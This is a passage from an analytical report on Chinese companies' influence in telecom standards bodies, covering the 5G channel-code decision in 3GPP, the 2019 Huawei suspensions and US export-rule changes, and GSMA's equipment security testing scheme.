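Radio signals pick up errors, so the transmitter adds redundant bits that let the receiver correct them. The scheme for adding these bits is called a channel code. 4G phones used turbo codes for data, and 3GPP had to decide what 5G would use. Qualcomm and many others favoured low-density parity-check (LDPC) codes, which dated from the 1960s and already worked in commercial equipment at very high speeds. Huawei favoured polar codes, which the Turkish engineer Erdal Arıkan had published in 2008. In theory, polar codes can approach the maximum rate for error-free transmission, but no commercial product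 used them yet. Ericsson, LG and several others wanted to keep turbo codes for at least some purposes.

The choice between LDPC and polar codes had commercial consequences. The basic LDPC patents had expired, but the important polar code patents were recent enough to still be in force. According to ABI Research, Samsung was the leading but not dominant holder of LDPC patents, and Huawei, Broadcom and Marvell also held many. Companies that had spent years designing chips for one code would also have an advantage if 3GPP chose it.

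The radio working group first compared the candidates closely in Gothenburg in August. Chinese companies were in all three camps. ZTE, Xiaomi, OPPO and vivo supported LDPC for data. Huawei, its chip subsidiary HiSilicon, China Mobile and China Unicom supported polar codes, as did Deutsche Telekom, Vodafone and Telecom Italia. CATT supported turbo codes with Ericsson and LG. The split suggests that Beijing had not given these companies a common instruction, or that they had not followed it. The group agreed to decide on the data channel at its next meeting and asked for more detail, especially on LDPC "in view of the situation in this meeting", according to chairman's notes quoted in *Observations on channel codes for NR eMBB data* (2016). AccelerComm, a British decoder designer, submitted the paper with Ericsson, Orange, LG, NEC and Sony.

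By the October meeting in Lisbon, the alliances had shifted. ZTE, Xiaomi, OPPO and vivo now supported using LDPC for large blocks of data and polar codes for small ones. So did China Telecom, Deutsche Telekom, the American company InterDigital and the Taiwanese chipmaker MediaTek. Lenovo and its subsidiary Motorola Mobility supported LDPC alone, as did Samsung, Nokia, Intel, Verizon and Qualcomm. Ericsson and its partners argued for LDPC combined with turbo codes. AccelerComm's *WF on channel codes for NR eMBB data* (2016) warned of "significant risk" in implementing polar codes, because no commercial implementation existed and some companies doubted that decoders would be efficient enough.

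The lists of supporters made backing for each proposal look stronger than it was. Huawei, HiSilicon and the British company Neul, which Huawei had bought, appeared separately on the combined proposal. Nokia and its subsidiary Alcatel-Lucent Shanghai Bell both appeared on the LDPC proposal. Several Indian participants, including Reliance Jio, had signed both proposals. When the group discussed whether one code would be enough, only Huawei wanted that code to be polar.

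Around three in the morning, the group chose LDPC for large blocks, according to Lenovo vice president Huang Ying's account in China Policy's *global 5G standards*. It had yet to choose a code for small blocks or set the exact boundary between the two sizes, which would lie between 128 and 1,024 bits. It also had to choose a code for the control channel, which carries short instructions such as when a phone should transmit. Huawei's side had claimed that polar codes outperformed an improved version of 4G's control code by 1.5 decibels when the decoders were equally complex. If so, a phone could receive the same instructions with about 30 per cent less signal power.

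The group finished the bargain in Reno, Nevada, in November, assigning LDPC codes to the whole data channel, including small blocks, and polar codes to the control channel. *The Politics of 5G Standardization* (2016), a report by Signals Research Group, a consultancy that attended, called the result "an agreement of sorts". The proposals list supporting companies, which is closer to a show of strength in a negotiation than to a ballot. Chinese press accounts nonetheless describe the meetings as rounds of voting, and TechNode (2018) says polar codes "won the vote" in Reno.

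Huawei failed to get polar codes chosen for the channel that carries most of the traffic, so they did not become the main code of 5G. But it did get a code that nobody had yet sold in a product into every 5G phone. According to TelecomLead's *Huawei presents award to 5G innovator Erdal Arikan*, Arıkan said at a Huawei award ceremony that polar codes would not have reached a standard within ten years without the company's directors and engineers. He had reason to praise his hosts, but few other companies had worked as hard on the idea.

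The agreement still affects engineers' work. In its study of 6G radio, 3GPP has taken LDPC and polar codes as the baseline, so anyone who wants something else must show that it's better. An engineer from ZTE is moderating the discussion of channel coding, according to 3GPP's *FL summary#1 for 6G channel coding* (2026), a draft for a February meeting. A moderator summarises companies' proposals and drafts the text for the group to consider. ZTE shared that job with Apple at the previous meeting, in November, according to 3GPP's *FL summary#1 for 6G channel coding* (2025). Moderators may have as much influence over a particular technology as the chair does, but counts of chairs don't include them.

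### The quarrel over Lenovo's vote

The 2016 meetings attracted little public attention in China until May 2018. By then the US government had banned American suppliers from selling to ZTE for seven years, after ZTE broke the rules on sales to Iran, and ZTE had suspended its main operations. On 9 May a post on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, drew attention to Lenovo's support for LDPC in Lisbon. Other posts accused Lenovo of betraying China by helping Qualcomm defeat Huawei.

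Lenovo's founder, Liu Chuanzhi, replied on 16 May in an open letter that the chairman and the president of its parent company also signed. Liu wrote that Lenovo had first supported LDPC. In the second round, in November, it had considered the country's overall industrial cooperation and "resolutely" chosen polar codes, although it had little technical experience with them. According to Caixin Global's *Patriotic Storm Trips Up Lenovo* (2018), he said Lenovo had followed two principles, protecting its own interests and safeguarding national and industrial development. Liu had also telephoned Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, who had no complaint about Lenovo's conduct. The two agreed that Chinese companies should be united and not "torn apart by outsiders", as translated in Sixth Tone's *China’s Tech Luminaries Back Lenovo Amid Public Backlash*.

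Huang, the Lenovo vice president, said the debates in 3GPP were mainly technical and concerned company interests rather than national ones, and that many other Chinese companies had also supported LDPC. Huawei and Lenovo had discussed their differences after Lisbon, before Lenovo changed its position. Wang Yanhui, who headed a Chinese phone industry alliance and had attended the meetings, confirmed her account.

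Both sides of the debate over Chinese influence can cite this story. Lenovo, a Chinese company, backed an American-led proposal against Huawei and faced no apparent penalty for 18 months. Yet its founder, Liu, said that national industrial cooperation had influenced its later choice, even though Lenovo knew little about the technology. Liu was writing to calm an angry public, so he had good reason to exaggerate Lenovo's patriotism. Huang was answering the same public, and stressing company interests did not help her much, so her account of Lisbon is rather more convincing. Lenovo probably supported LDPC for its own reasons and then accepted polar codes partly to repair relations with Huawei. Companies in other countries also trade support like this.

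The quarrel may have mattered more than the vote. 3GPP publishes its meeting documents, so anyone in China can see whom a Chinese company supported. After 2018, a delegate from Lenovo or Xiaomi had to consider how a choice would look on Chinese social media if relations with Washington worsened, as well as the technology and the company's patents. This could put pressure on companies even without a government order. The People's Daily website carried a commentary defending Lenovo's record, which suggests that officials were not leading the attack, at least not by then.

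### How Western governments responded

American officials have mostly concluded that their own companies should do more. The White House's May 2023 national standards strategy for critical and emerging technology called for more research funding and wider American participation, and left private companies in charge. Washington also removed some of the obstacles its export rules had created for them. Foreign Affairs' *China Is Still Winning the Battle for 5G—and 6G* is more pessimistic. It blames American complacency and Beijing's support for Huawei, whose equipment had spread across rural America by 2012, including areas around bases with nuclear weapons. Its argument is about who sells and controls the equipment, but a country could lose its equipment makers while its engineers remained influential in 3GPP, as American ones have.

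The European Union changed the voting at ETSI. Unlike most European standards bodies, ETSI lets companies vote directly, and larger companies pay higher fees and have more votes. In a strategy of February 2022, the European Commission complained that some multinationals had more votes than the bodies that represented whole countries. The Commission was worried because European laws often rely on standards like ETSI's. A product that follows a "harmonised" standard, one that the Commission has requested and then accepted, is legally presumed to comply with the law.

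The EU amended its standardisation law in December 2022, effective July 2023. For work the Commission requests, only representatives of national standards bodies may now decide whether to accept the request, which projects to start and whether to adopt, revise or withdraw the result. Companies from any country may still draft texts and argue for them.

The law names no country. It took votes from Qualcomm and Apple as well as from Huawei, so its supporters could present it as protection against corporate influence in general. It does not affect most of 3GPP's work, since the Commission does not request most mobile specifications. For the standards it does cover, it gives Europeans a final veto without losing much expertise, because foreign engineers can still contribute. However, national delegates may know less about the technology than the companies they overrule. The approach would be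 harder to copy in a body without national members.

### What happens without formal votes

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains the main protocols of the internet, has no corporate members. Anyone may join its mailing lists, and participants speak as individuals, though most have employers who pay for their time. Working groups decide by "rough consensus". The chair must make sure that the group has answered every serious technical objection, but the group need not satisfy everyone who raised one. The IETF's 2014 guidance on consensus argues that five people in favour and a hundred against might still amount to rough consensus, if the group has dealt with any technical objections from the hundred.

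Under this rule, a company gains little by sending thirty employees to repeat the same opinion. But the chair has to judge which objections are serious, so a biased chair could do more damage than in 3GPP, where opponents can at least force a vote that needs 71 per cent to pass. Appeals to the IETF's steering group reduce that risk. Huawei's engineers have been among the more frequent authors of IETF specifications for years, and some have chaired working groups, but few people claim that Huawei therefore controls the internet's protocols.

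The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes standards for web pages, gives each corporate member one vote and works mostly by consensus. Beihang University in Beijing became one of its host institutions in 2013, alongside universities and research centres in the United States, Europe and Japan. Alibaba, Huawei, Tencent and other Chinese companies are members, and Chinese companies have led its work on "mini-apps", small programs that run inside a larger one such as WeChat. Mini-apps are much more common in China than elsewhere. A Chinese company can lead a group on such a subject partly because few Western companies care enough to compete for the job.

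Huawei did much worse when it tried to replace the internet's basic protocol. In September 2019, together with Chinese state-owned operators and MIIT, it presented a plan called "New IP" to the ITU, the UN telecoms agency. Huawei's engineers argued that the existing protocol was too rigid for future uses such as holographic calls and remote surgery, and that the ITU should design a new one from the top down. Governments hold formal authority in the ITU, so critics saw the choice of forum as an attempt to move decisions from engineers to states. They also feared that the design would help a central authority identify users and cut them off. Huawei replied that it was working on a purely technical problem.

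In March 2020 the IETF told the ITU that it saw no need to replace the existing internet protocols. It argued that they had adapted to new demands before and that a second set would split the network. The United States and European governments also objected. The ITU's study groups did not agree to take the plan forward, and by the end of 2020 it had stalled, although related ideas later appeared under other names. Huawei had its government's support, a prominent place in the ITU and a fully worked-out proposal, but could not overcome determined opposition. Even if the ITU had adopted New IP, equipment makers and network operators elsewhere could have ignored it, since ITU recommendations are voluntary unless a government makes them law.

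### Telling influence from control

The polar code decision and the failure of New IP suggest that the important question is whether Huawei can win when other companies are determined to stop it. In 2016 Huawei lost the data channel, which its opponents cared about most, and won the control channel, which they cared about less and where polar codes had a plausible technical advantage. Its influence was greatest where it had worked longest on a problem and others had less to lose. The same is true of Qualcomm, and few American critics describe its strength in 3GPP as capture.

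A company that controlled a working group, rather than just leading it, could repeatedly get texts adopted over sustained opposition from its main rivals, or force through a technique that most engineers thought worse than the alternative. Blocking proposals could also be a form of control. If Chinese companies reliably voted together and cast more than 29 per cent of the votes, they could stop any proposal and demand concessions for letting it through. 3GPP's caps on corporate groups would not prevent this if the companies were formally independent.

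How Chinese companies divide is therefore better evidence than how many chairs they hold. In August 2016 they were in three camps, and by October many of them had moved towards Huawei. Critics can read this as discipline, but several Western and Taiwanese companies had moved with them or had supported polar codes from the start, and the new position was a compromise that gave each side something. One decision is not enough to tell which explanation is right. Since 2016, the quarrel over Lenovo and American sanctions on Huawei have also given Chinese companies more reason to stay together.

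Researchers could test whether Chinese companies act together by comparing how often Chinese operators and equipment makers side with Huawei with how often European operators side with Ericsson or Nokia. Because election ballots are secret, they would have to rely on the few technical votes and the much more numerous lists of companies that support each proposal. Operators' choices would be especially informative because operators usually want several competing suppliers. If China Mobile regularly supported Huawei proposals that would leave it dependent on one supplier, that would be stronger evidence of government direction than the number of vice-chair posts Chinese companies hold.

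## The 2019 suspensions: can a body keep a blacklisted member?

Huawei's gains in 3GPP came from engineers who had sat in its working groups for years. In May 2019, several other industry bodies cut back that kind of access within days of the US export listing, although the listing did not require it. The extent of the cuts is less clear than the headlines suggested, because a name missing from a web page, a limit on meetings and a cancelled membership looked much the same from outside.

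### Two weeks in May

The US Bureau of Industry and Security added Huawei and 68 of its affiliates outside the United States to the Entity List on 16 May. On 17 May Huawei told JEDEC, which sets standards for memory chips, that it was voluntarily suspending its membership until the US government lifted the restrictions. A JEDEC spokesperson gave this account to Nikkei Asian Review, and iPhone in Canada's *Wi-Fi Alliance, SD Association Limit Huawei's Access to Future Standards* (2019) relays it. "Voluntarily" probably means that Huawei acted before JEDEC had to decide on its membership. Huawei had something to lose, since its representative Frank Yang was a vice-chairman. JEDEC's website still listed him as a director about a week later.

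The other cases became public around 24 May. Nikkei reported that the Wi-Fi Alliance, which certifies Wi-Fi products, had "temporarily restricted" Huawei's participation, and that the SD Association, which sets memory card standards, had removed the company from its member list. Android Authority's *HUAWEI pushed out of Wi-Fi Alliance* (2019) used stronger wording, describing the restriction as a temporary loss of membership, and TechNode's *Huawei shrugs off impact of losing access to standards setters* (2019) reported that the SD Association had "expelled" Huawei from its list.

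Neither body described it that way. The Wi-Fi Alliance said, in a statement Android Authority printed in the same article, that it was complying with the order "without revoking" Huawei's membership and had restricted only the activities the order covered. The Wi-Fi Alliance (2019) published the same wording itself on 29 May. The SD Association at first said only that it was complying with the Commerce Department. On 29 May it told the Chinese news outlet Caixin that it had not suspended Huawei, but admitted limiting the company's role, according to *Memory Card Industry Group Denies Suspending Huawei’s Membership* (Hou and Li, 2019).

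The evidence about Bluetooth is thinner. *Huawei reinstated membership by industry associations of SD cards, Bluetooth, Wi-Fi*, from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, names the Bluetooth Special Interest Group, which looks after the Bluetooth standard, among the bodies that suspended Huawei and then listed it again. But it does not quote the group on either step.

By the early hours of 29 May, American time, Huawei was back on the SD Association's list. It reappeared on the Wi-Fi Alliance's list later that day, and on JEDEC's and the Bluetooth group's at about the same time. A Huawei representative said that the SD Association had never cancelled the membership but had temporarily modified it to comply with the order, according to an update to Android Authority's *HUAWEI was reinstated in the SD Association* (2019).

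Export law did not change between 24 and 29 May, so the bodies must have changed their minds about what it required, or about how to show that they were obeying it. According to a person familiar with the matter, cited by CGTN via the Chinese news site The Paper, the suspensions were an emergency response that the bodies would reverse once they were sure there was no problem. That seems likely, but restoring Huawei's name did not necessarily let it participate as before. When BIS loosened its rules in September 2022, the Wi-Fi Alliance (2022) welcomed a change that let all its members "fully collaborate", which suggests that it had kept some limits on Huawei for more than three years.

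### What Huawei lost

Huawei could still build phones with Wi-Fi and memory cards. Sun Yanbiao, an industry expert, told Caixin that the company would keep using SD cards but have less say in the standard. CGTN, however, gave the impression that relisting allowed Huawei to use the cards again. Sun's version is more plausible, because the specifications were open to the whole industry, and ChannelNews' *Huawei Forced To Modify Membership* also reported that losing membership had not stopped Huawei from using Wi-Fi or SD cards.

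It is less clear whether Huawei lost the use of the Wi-Fi logo. Android Authority wrote that Huawei could use the logo again after its name returned, which implies that it had lost that right for a few days. The Wi-Fi Alliance did not say in its statement whether certification was among the restricted activities. Huawei could presumably have submitted a phone for testing, but if the phone had failed, an American engineer might have needed a licence to explain why.

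Huawei clearly lost early access to future specifications and a chance to shape them. Android Authority's warning that this could make it "far less competitive" in the long term was probably too pessimistic, at least for Wi-Fi. The IEEE, which writes the underlying standard, kept its standards work open to employees of listed companies throughout, according to its president. Huawei's engineers could therefore still debate the next version of Wi-Fi there while another American body kept them out of some of its activities.

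Huawei responded mildly in public, telling Nikkei that it valued its relationships with the associations and understood "the difficult situation they are in". It had good reason to avoid a quarrel. According to CGTN, the company's annual report listed more than 400 key positions in standards organisations, industry alliances and open-source communities, and over 5,000 standards proposals in 2018.

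### The IEEE's peer reviewers

The IEEE kept Huawei's engineers in its standards work, but on 22 May it asked its volunteers to stop involving Huawei employees in the confidential review of journal manuscripts. As a New York corporation, the IEEE feared that sending an unpublished manuscript to a Huawei reviewer might count as an export.

Posts on social media falsely claimed that the IEEE had banned Huawei's employees altogether, but the real restriction still caused a lot of anger. The China Computer Federation said on 30 May that it would suspend cooperation with the IEEE's publications division, according to siliconindia's *Science publisher IEEE lifts ban on Huawei reviewers*, which draws on the state news agency Xinhua. The next day the US government gave the IEEE the clarification it had asked for, and on 2 June its president, José Moura, told members in an email, *A message from the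 IEEE President* (2019), that it had lifted the restriction.

South China Morning Post's *US-based engineering body IEEE reinstates Huawei employees to peer review process* stresses the backlash from Chinese scientists, while Moura, in *IEEE President's Column*, stresses the legal reply and says the IEEE was seeking guidance the whole time. He was defending his organisation, but the dates support his account, because the IEEE lifted the restriction two days after the reply. He also apologised for any miscommunication. The backlash did show that an American body that follows an overly cautious, mistaken reading of the law can lose Chinese partners within a week, long before any prosecutor would act.

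On 2 June, the IEEE (2019) issued guidance on how a listed company's staff could take part in an American body. They could remain members, speak at conferences open to the public, and review and edit papers. They could also sit on executive committees and vote on elections, logistics and strategy. They could join an email list for technical discussion if the list was open or had a public archive. They could order an IEEE coffee mug, which is also an export, from the United States for delivery to their homes. For private technical conversations, the IEEE told members to ask their own lawyers.

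This was easier for the IEEE than for most bodies, because its members are individuals and much of its work is published. FIRST, a forum where security teams exchange confidential warnings, could not rely on publication in the same way and suspended Huawei later in 2019.

### Four repairs in five years

BIS took four measures between May 2019 and July 2024 to let Americans work on standards alongside listed companies. Industry complaints about the gaps in one measure usually led to the next.

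| Measure | Who could receive information | What Americans could share | For which work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary licence, May 2019 | Huawei and its listed affiliates | Information needed for 5G standards | 5G standards in a recognised international body |
| June 2020 rule | Huawei and its listed affiliates | Low-level technology | Writing or revising standards in a qualifying organisation |
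| September 2022 rule | Any company listed under the same provision as Huawei | Low-level technology and software, and some cryptography | Developing, testing or applying a voluntary standard meant for publication |
| July 2024 rule | Anyone, as far as BIS's rules are concerned | The same | Any standard already public or meant for publication |

The temporary licence dealt with the most urgent worry, the 5G meetings. The law firm Goodwin noted that the licence also covered support for existing Huawei networks and phones, and some disclosure of security flaws. Exporters had to certify in writing how each transfer qualified. The licence did not help with standards for memory chips or Wi-Fi, which is one reason it did not resolve the problem for the bodies in the news that week.

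In its later history of these events, BIS says it extended the licence until August 2020 but omits that it had removed the 5G clause a year earlier, which the law firm Wiley recorded in *U.S. Commerce Department Clarifies Rules for Dealing with Huawei in Standards Setting* (2020). BIS issued its 2019 advisory opinion instead, so companies had less explicit permission in the winter of 2019 than in the first week after the listing.

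The June 2020 rule restored a permission and extended it beyond 5G. But it covered only Huawei and its affiliates, and it applied only within a "standards organization", a term whose definition BIS took from a federal policy document on voluntary standards. Lawyers at Gesmer Updegrove said this definition fitted some traditional standards institutes but not consortia, and the Wi-Fi Alliance is a consortium. The rule also left doubts about product testing and did not clearly cover software, which engineers often have to share when they develop standards such as those for video compression.

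### Nokia's pause in the O-RAN Alliance

The limit to Huawei caused a problem in August 2021 in the O-RAN Alliance, which Huawei had not joined. The alliance writes specifications that let mobile operators combine radio equipment from different makers. Its founders include AT&T, Deutsche Telekom and China Mobile, and American politicians liked the idea because it might produce alternatives to Huawei and ZTE. Nokia, one of its most active members, stopped its technical work there because some other participants were on the Entity List. Fierce Network's *Nokia pauses O-RAN Alliance work* cites a Politico report naming them as Kindroid, Phytium and Inspur. TelecomLead's *Nokia puts its O-RAN Alliance on hold, citing US policy concerns* places only Kindroid and Phytium on the list and says that the Pentagon had barred Inspur from federal procurement.

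An American engineer could therefore explain low-level technology to Huawei in a qualifying standards organisation, but needed a licence to explain the same thing to Phytium, even though Phytium was much less prominent. Nokia, a Finnish company, faced the same restriction on any American technology it shared.

In September the O-RAN Alliance announced that its board had changed its "participation documents and procedures", and left each participant to judge whether the changes were enough. Nokia resumed work at once. According to TelecomTV's *Nokia gets back on the O-RAN Alliance track*, the alliance gave no details of the changes. The Mobile Network's *Nokia re-commits to O-RAN Alliance* reports that Nokia had hinted it would return if the alliance found a legal workaround like those that let companies contribute alongside Huawei in ETSI and 3GPP. So the alliance may have moved closer to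 ETSI's and 3GPP's procedures, perhaps by opening more of its documents, but outsiders could not check.

The alliance's weakness seems to have been a lack of openness. According to a reader's comment on IEEE ComSoc's *Juniper to integrate RAN Intelligent Controller with Intel's FlexRAN platform* (2021), the European Commission assessed the alliance and found that it did not make essential information easily accessible to everyone interested, and that its procedures were not open at every stage. A blog comment is poor evidence of what the Commission wrote, but if it is right, the alliance lacked the openness that had protected 3GPP.

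Some critics thought no procedural change could be enough. Strand Consult, a Danish firm long wary of the technology on security grounds, counted 44 members that it called state-owned or aligned with the Chinese military, more than a fifth of the total. Its founder, John Strand, told the press that Chinese firms had "disproportionate authority" in the alliance. His count, like the counts of chairs in 3GPP, shows that these firms were present but doesn't measure their influence. The firm also objected that these members received new specifications every six months, but members write the specifications for any equipment maker to follow, so there is little point in keeping them secret.

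### From permission to exemption

BIS extended its permission to other listed companies in September 2022, a year after Nokia's pause. The new rule replaced the definition that had troubled consortia with a test based on the purpose of the work. It covered testing and software, and it allowed certain more sensitive cryptography because BIS worried that badly standardised encryption would make 5G networks less secure. But Wiley warned clients in *Commerce Revises Export Rules on Entity List Companies Involved in Standard-Related Activities* (2022) that a one-to-one technical exchange with a listed company's representative would probably need a licence if it fell outside the standards work.

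The rule also had less obvious gaps. Americans still had to check whether anyone in the room fell under a different restriction, such as the controls on military users. One commenter complained of having to "over screen" participants and to keep repeating the checks in case BIS had restricted someone new. The rule also covered only voluntary standards. Engineers working on a draft often cannot know whether it will stay voluntary, because a government may later write it into law. Commenters gave aircraft standards as an example. Other commenters read the wording as excluding tests against a standard that was already public.

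The July 2024 rule removed these difficulties by taking the information outside the export regulations instead of adding another permission, so a new list or a new restriction on some class of user does not affect whether it can be shared. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave civil aviation as an example of what was at stake. Russian and American aviation authorities both take part in the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets safety standards for flying, even though US controls on Russia extend well beyond the Entity List.

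Wiley's *Commerce Department Removes Key Export Control Barriers for U.S. Industry Participants* (2024) reminded companies that the exemption does not affect the separate regulations on military exports. The exemption covers only lightly controlled technology, so it helps a great deal with phones and much less with the most advanced chips.

### Affiliates in 2025 and 2026

The main changes since then concern who counts as listed. In 2019 BIS named Huawei's 68 affiliates one by one. The Affiliates Rule, which BIS has suspended until January 2027, would instead cover any foreign company at least half owned by listed ones. Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025) describes the first suspension as part of a trade deal with China. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) reports that Beijing suspended its restrictions on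 rare earth exports in return. BIS has not said whether it will change the rule before applying it.

The rule would change little for most standards work. The 2024 exemption does not depend on who receives the information, so a half-owned subsidiary of Huawei could still attend a working group. The rule would matter for everything else that members tell each other, such as unpublished product plans or advice that isn't for a standard. The National Law Review points out that the government's list would no longer be complete, so companies would have to find out who owns the firms they deal with. Few industry bodies ask their members who owns them. The rule would not cover Futurewei, Huawei's American research subsidiary, because it excludes companies in the United States.

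While the rule is suspended, a body that wants to write its membership terms around it cannot tell whether it will apply in February 2027, because that may depend on a negotiation about minerals.

### RISC-V moves to Switzerland

The RISC-V Foundation tried to avoid such uncertainty by moving its legal home. It oversaw a free design for the basic instructions a processor understands, developed by researchers with Pentagon support. It had more than 325 members, including Qualcomm, Alibaba and Huawei. In November 2019 Reuters' *US-based chip-tech group moving to Switzerland over trade curb fears* reported that the foundation would leave the United States after several foreign members raised concerns about possible trade restrictions.

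The foundation said it had voted for the move at its summit in December 2018, five months before Huawei's listing, so the listing was not the original reason. It also said it was not responding to any one country, company or event, according to Tom's Hardware's *RISC-V Plans to Move From the US to Switzerland*. Its members already had other grounds for concern, since Washington had cut off ZTE's American suppliers earlier in 2018. Calista Redmond, the chief executive, said the foundation's work had faced no restrictions so far but that members feared "possible geopolitical disruption". The Elec reports that the board approved the move unanimously.

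Being based in Switzerland probably reassured foreign members, who had told Redmond that they would be "a lot more comfortable" if the foundation were not American. It also makes the foundation harder for the US government to control. It does little for the American members, who have to obey US export law wherever they meet. US law interrupted the O-RAN Alliance's work even though the alliance issued its statement from Germany and its dispute began with a Finnish company. Publishing its specifications for anyone to use gives RISC-V better protection. Even so, in October 2023, more than three years after the foundation became Swiss, several members of Congress urged the Biden administration to restrict American companies' work on RISC-V.

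### What lets a body keep a listed member

A body can fairly easily keep a listed company as a member, because the Entity List does not forbid it. Including the company's engineers in technical discussions is harder, and before 2024 it depended mostly on how much of the discussion was public. 3GPP publishes its meeting documents and the IEEE had open email lists and conferences, so neither had to shut Huawei out of its technical work. The Wi-Fi Alliance and the SD Association did more in private, and both had to impose some restriction. The 2024 exemption has made private drafting safer, provided that the final standard is public. Working in public is still the better protection for a body whose members also discuss matters other than standards.

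It also helps if a body can limit a member's participation without expelling it. The Wi-Fi Alliance could say that Huawei was still a member because it had restricted only certain activities, and it could lift those limits without having to readmit Huawei. But temporary limits can last for years. If the Wi-Fi Alliance did restrict Huawei until 2022, the company spent three years as a member that could not participate fully.

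The bodies most embarrassed in 2019 were working out their rules in public. The IEEE published its item-by-item guidance 17 days after Huawei's listing, though lawyers could have written all of it in advance. A body with such guidance ready could have told journalists on 16 May which activities would continue. Gesmer Updegrove's lawyers say they helped many clients adapt their procedures so that Huawei could take part, but that some clients adopted processes they would not otherwise have thought necessary. Such processes are hardest for small bodies to take on.

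These arrangements would not have been enough if the US government had been unwilling to change its position. BIS answered the IEEE's narrow question about manuscripts within about nine days, but took more than three years to give consortia a rule they could use with confidence. It eased the restrictions because American companies could show that the rules were hurting them and helping their foreign rivals. The case would have been much weaker for a body whose American members had less to lose from staying silent, or whose members exchanged information that Washington wanted to keep from China.

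## GSMA: can a mixed trade body vouch for a rival's equipment?

In 2019, the standards bodies had to work out what Americans could tell Huawei, while GSMA, the trade association of mobile network operators, had to work out what it could say about the company. Washington wanted its allies to keep Huawei out of their 5G networks, but many GSMA members had built their 4G networks with Huawei equipment. GSMA also had a scheme for testing that equipment, so it could hardly avoid the subject.

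### Who sits on the board and who pays

GSMA's full members are licensed mobile operators. Equipment makers such as Huawei and Ericsson join as associates, which can send engineers to many working groups but have no seats on the board. GSMA had 1,176 members of all kinds in November 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

The GSMA's 26-member board consists of the director general and executives from 25 operators. The current board was elected to serve until the end of December 2026 (GSMA, 2024). Three members come from Chinese state-owned companies: He Biao of China Mobile, Huang Zhiyong of China Telecom and Hao Liqian of China Unicom. Two come from American operators, Thaddeus Arroyo of AT&T and Joe Russo of Verizon. European groups hold more seats than either country's companies, and one of them, Deutsche Telekom, controls T-Mobile US. The chair is Gopal Vittal of India's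 Bharti Airtel, whom the board has re-elected to serve until December 2028, according to Business Standard's *Gopal Vittal re-elected GSMA Chair for second term until December 2028*. Below the board, China Mobile chairs a task force of 34 members from 18 countries that works on adding new services to 5G calls.

For every £1 that operators paid in fees in 2025, GSMA raised £10 from other sources, including trade shows, commercial services and donors. Its largest show, in Barcelona, drew more than 109,000 people and 2,900 exhibitors, sponsors and partners that year, and another takes place in Shanghai every June. GSMA lists its reliance on events as one of its nine principal risks. Another is geopolitical instability, which could affect its events, governance and members' involvement.

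The cancellation of the Barcelona show in 2020 made that reliance obvious. Commsrisk, a website critical of GSMA, wrote that the association had to cut a fifth of its staff that year and that Huawei was one of its major sponsors.

GSMA therefore had financial reasons not to offend Huawei. But the operators on its board had a simpler reason to defend the company: they bought from it. Most of them could agree that networks should be secure and that competition among suppliers keeps prices down. A board that included both China Mobile and Verizon was always unlikely to agree on whether a particular maker was safe.

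### The statement of February 2019

In early 2019, GSMA's director general, Mats Granryd, wrote to members proposing that the board discuss Huawei at its Barcelona meeting the same month, according to a Reuters report on NDTV. The United States and Australia had already restricted the company, and the European Commission was considering a de facto ban.

On 14 February GSMA published a statement to European policymakers that did not name Huawei. GSMA warned that disrupting the supply of equipment would raise costs and delay 5G in Europe "by years", and might endanger the 4G networks on which operators planned to build 5G. It also said that operators and some government security agencies had tested mobile equipment for years and had found no evidence of wrongdoing. GSMA offered to help design a common testing and certification regime for Europe and began assembling a task force of European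 operators to extend existing schemes.

Within a week, CTIA, which represents American operators in Washington, objected that GSMA did not speak for "all wireless operators or all regions", according to a Bloomberg report on TechCentral. A GSMA spokesman replied that the statement was about Europe and did not reflect the views of every member. The version of the statement on GSMA's website ends with a note that American operators had agreed on a different view.

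The two groups' commercial interests were closer than this exchange suggests. CTIA had urged the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, to analyse costs and benefits before restricting suppliers, and had warned against "a patchwork approach" with different rules in each region. But European operators had more to lose. Bloomberg described Huawei's equipment as comparable to Ericsson's or Nokia's but cheaper. Deutsche Telekom, Vodafone and BT had each warned about the cost of exclusion before GSMA did, so its statement can be explained without assuming that Chinese members dictated it.

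The claim about testing was the weakest part. Finding no wrongdoing in equipment that operators had already installed is some evidence that Huawei had behaved well, but little evidence of what the company might do under pressure in a crisis, which was Washington's main worry. GSMA's remedy, a testing regime, had the same limitation. Lincoln Daily News' *Telecoms industry sees need to tighten network security, regardless of Huawei*, a Reuters report from the Barcelona show, described the proposed regime as a way to protect networks from hackers.

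### How the testing scheme works

The Network Equipment Security Assurance Scheme (NESAS) is a joint project of GSMA and 3GPP. It combines an audit of how a company develops its products with a test of the products themselves.

3GPP's engineers write the product tests, with a separate security specification for each kind of equipment, such as a base station or the database of subscribers' records. A typical test checks whether the equipment has unnecessary network ports open, or whether it keeps working when it receives malformed messages. Engineers from Huawei, Ericsson, Nokia and other makers take part, so these companies help write the tests for their own equipment. GSMA's working groups set the requirements for the development process.

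The process audit comes first. Under GSMA's *Network Equipment Security Assurance Scheme* (2020), GSMA appoints and contracts the auditing firms, and the equipment maker selects one of them. The auditors examine how the maker designs, builds and maintains a product line. In 2020 the audit had 20 requirements. For example, the maker had to control changes to its source code, give each software release a unique identifier and tell customers about security fixes.

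The maker then builds a product under the audited process and declares that it has done so. It chooses a GSMA-authorised laboratory, which must be accredited under ISO 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories. The laboratory checks the evidence for the declaration, runs the 3GPP tests and writes a report.

That report goes to the maker, which shares it with customers and others "at its discretion", according to the copy of GSMA's 2020 press release on Converge Digest. GSMA publishes a summary of the audit and lists the products that conform. Operators may ask for the audit result before buying, and governments may take it into account, but no one has to accept it.

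The maker also signs a private agreement with the laboratory for the test (GSMA slides, 2023). So a company hires the people who judge its product, as is normal in product certification. Laboratories have a reason to be strict because they could lose their accreditation, but a maker that finds one too strict can use another next time.

### Huawei's and ZTE's results

In 2020 GSMA announced that Ericsson, Huawei, Nokia and ZTE had passed the audit. ZTE met all 20 requirements for its 5G radio and core network products, according to GSMA's *ZTE NESAS Audit Summary Report* (2020). Huawei (2021) announced the following May that its 5G core network was the first to complete both parts of the scheme.

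The Chinese companies have used the scheme much more than their competitors. GSMA's website lists 58 product evaluations that laboratories completed between January 2020 and May 2024, and Huawei and ZTE account for 43 of them.

| Maker | Evaluations | By CAICT (China) | By European laboratories | By Palindrome (US) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
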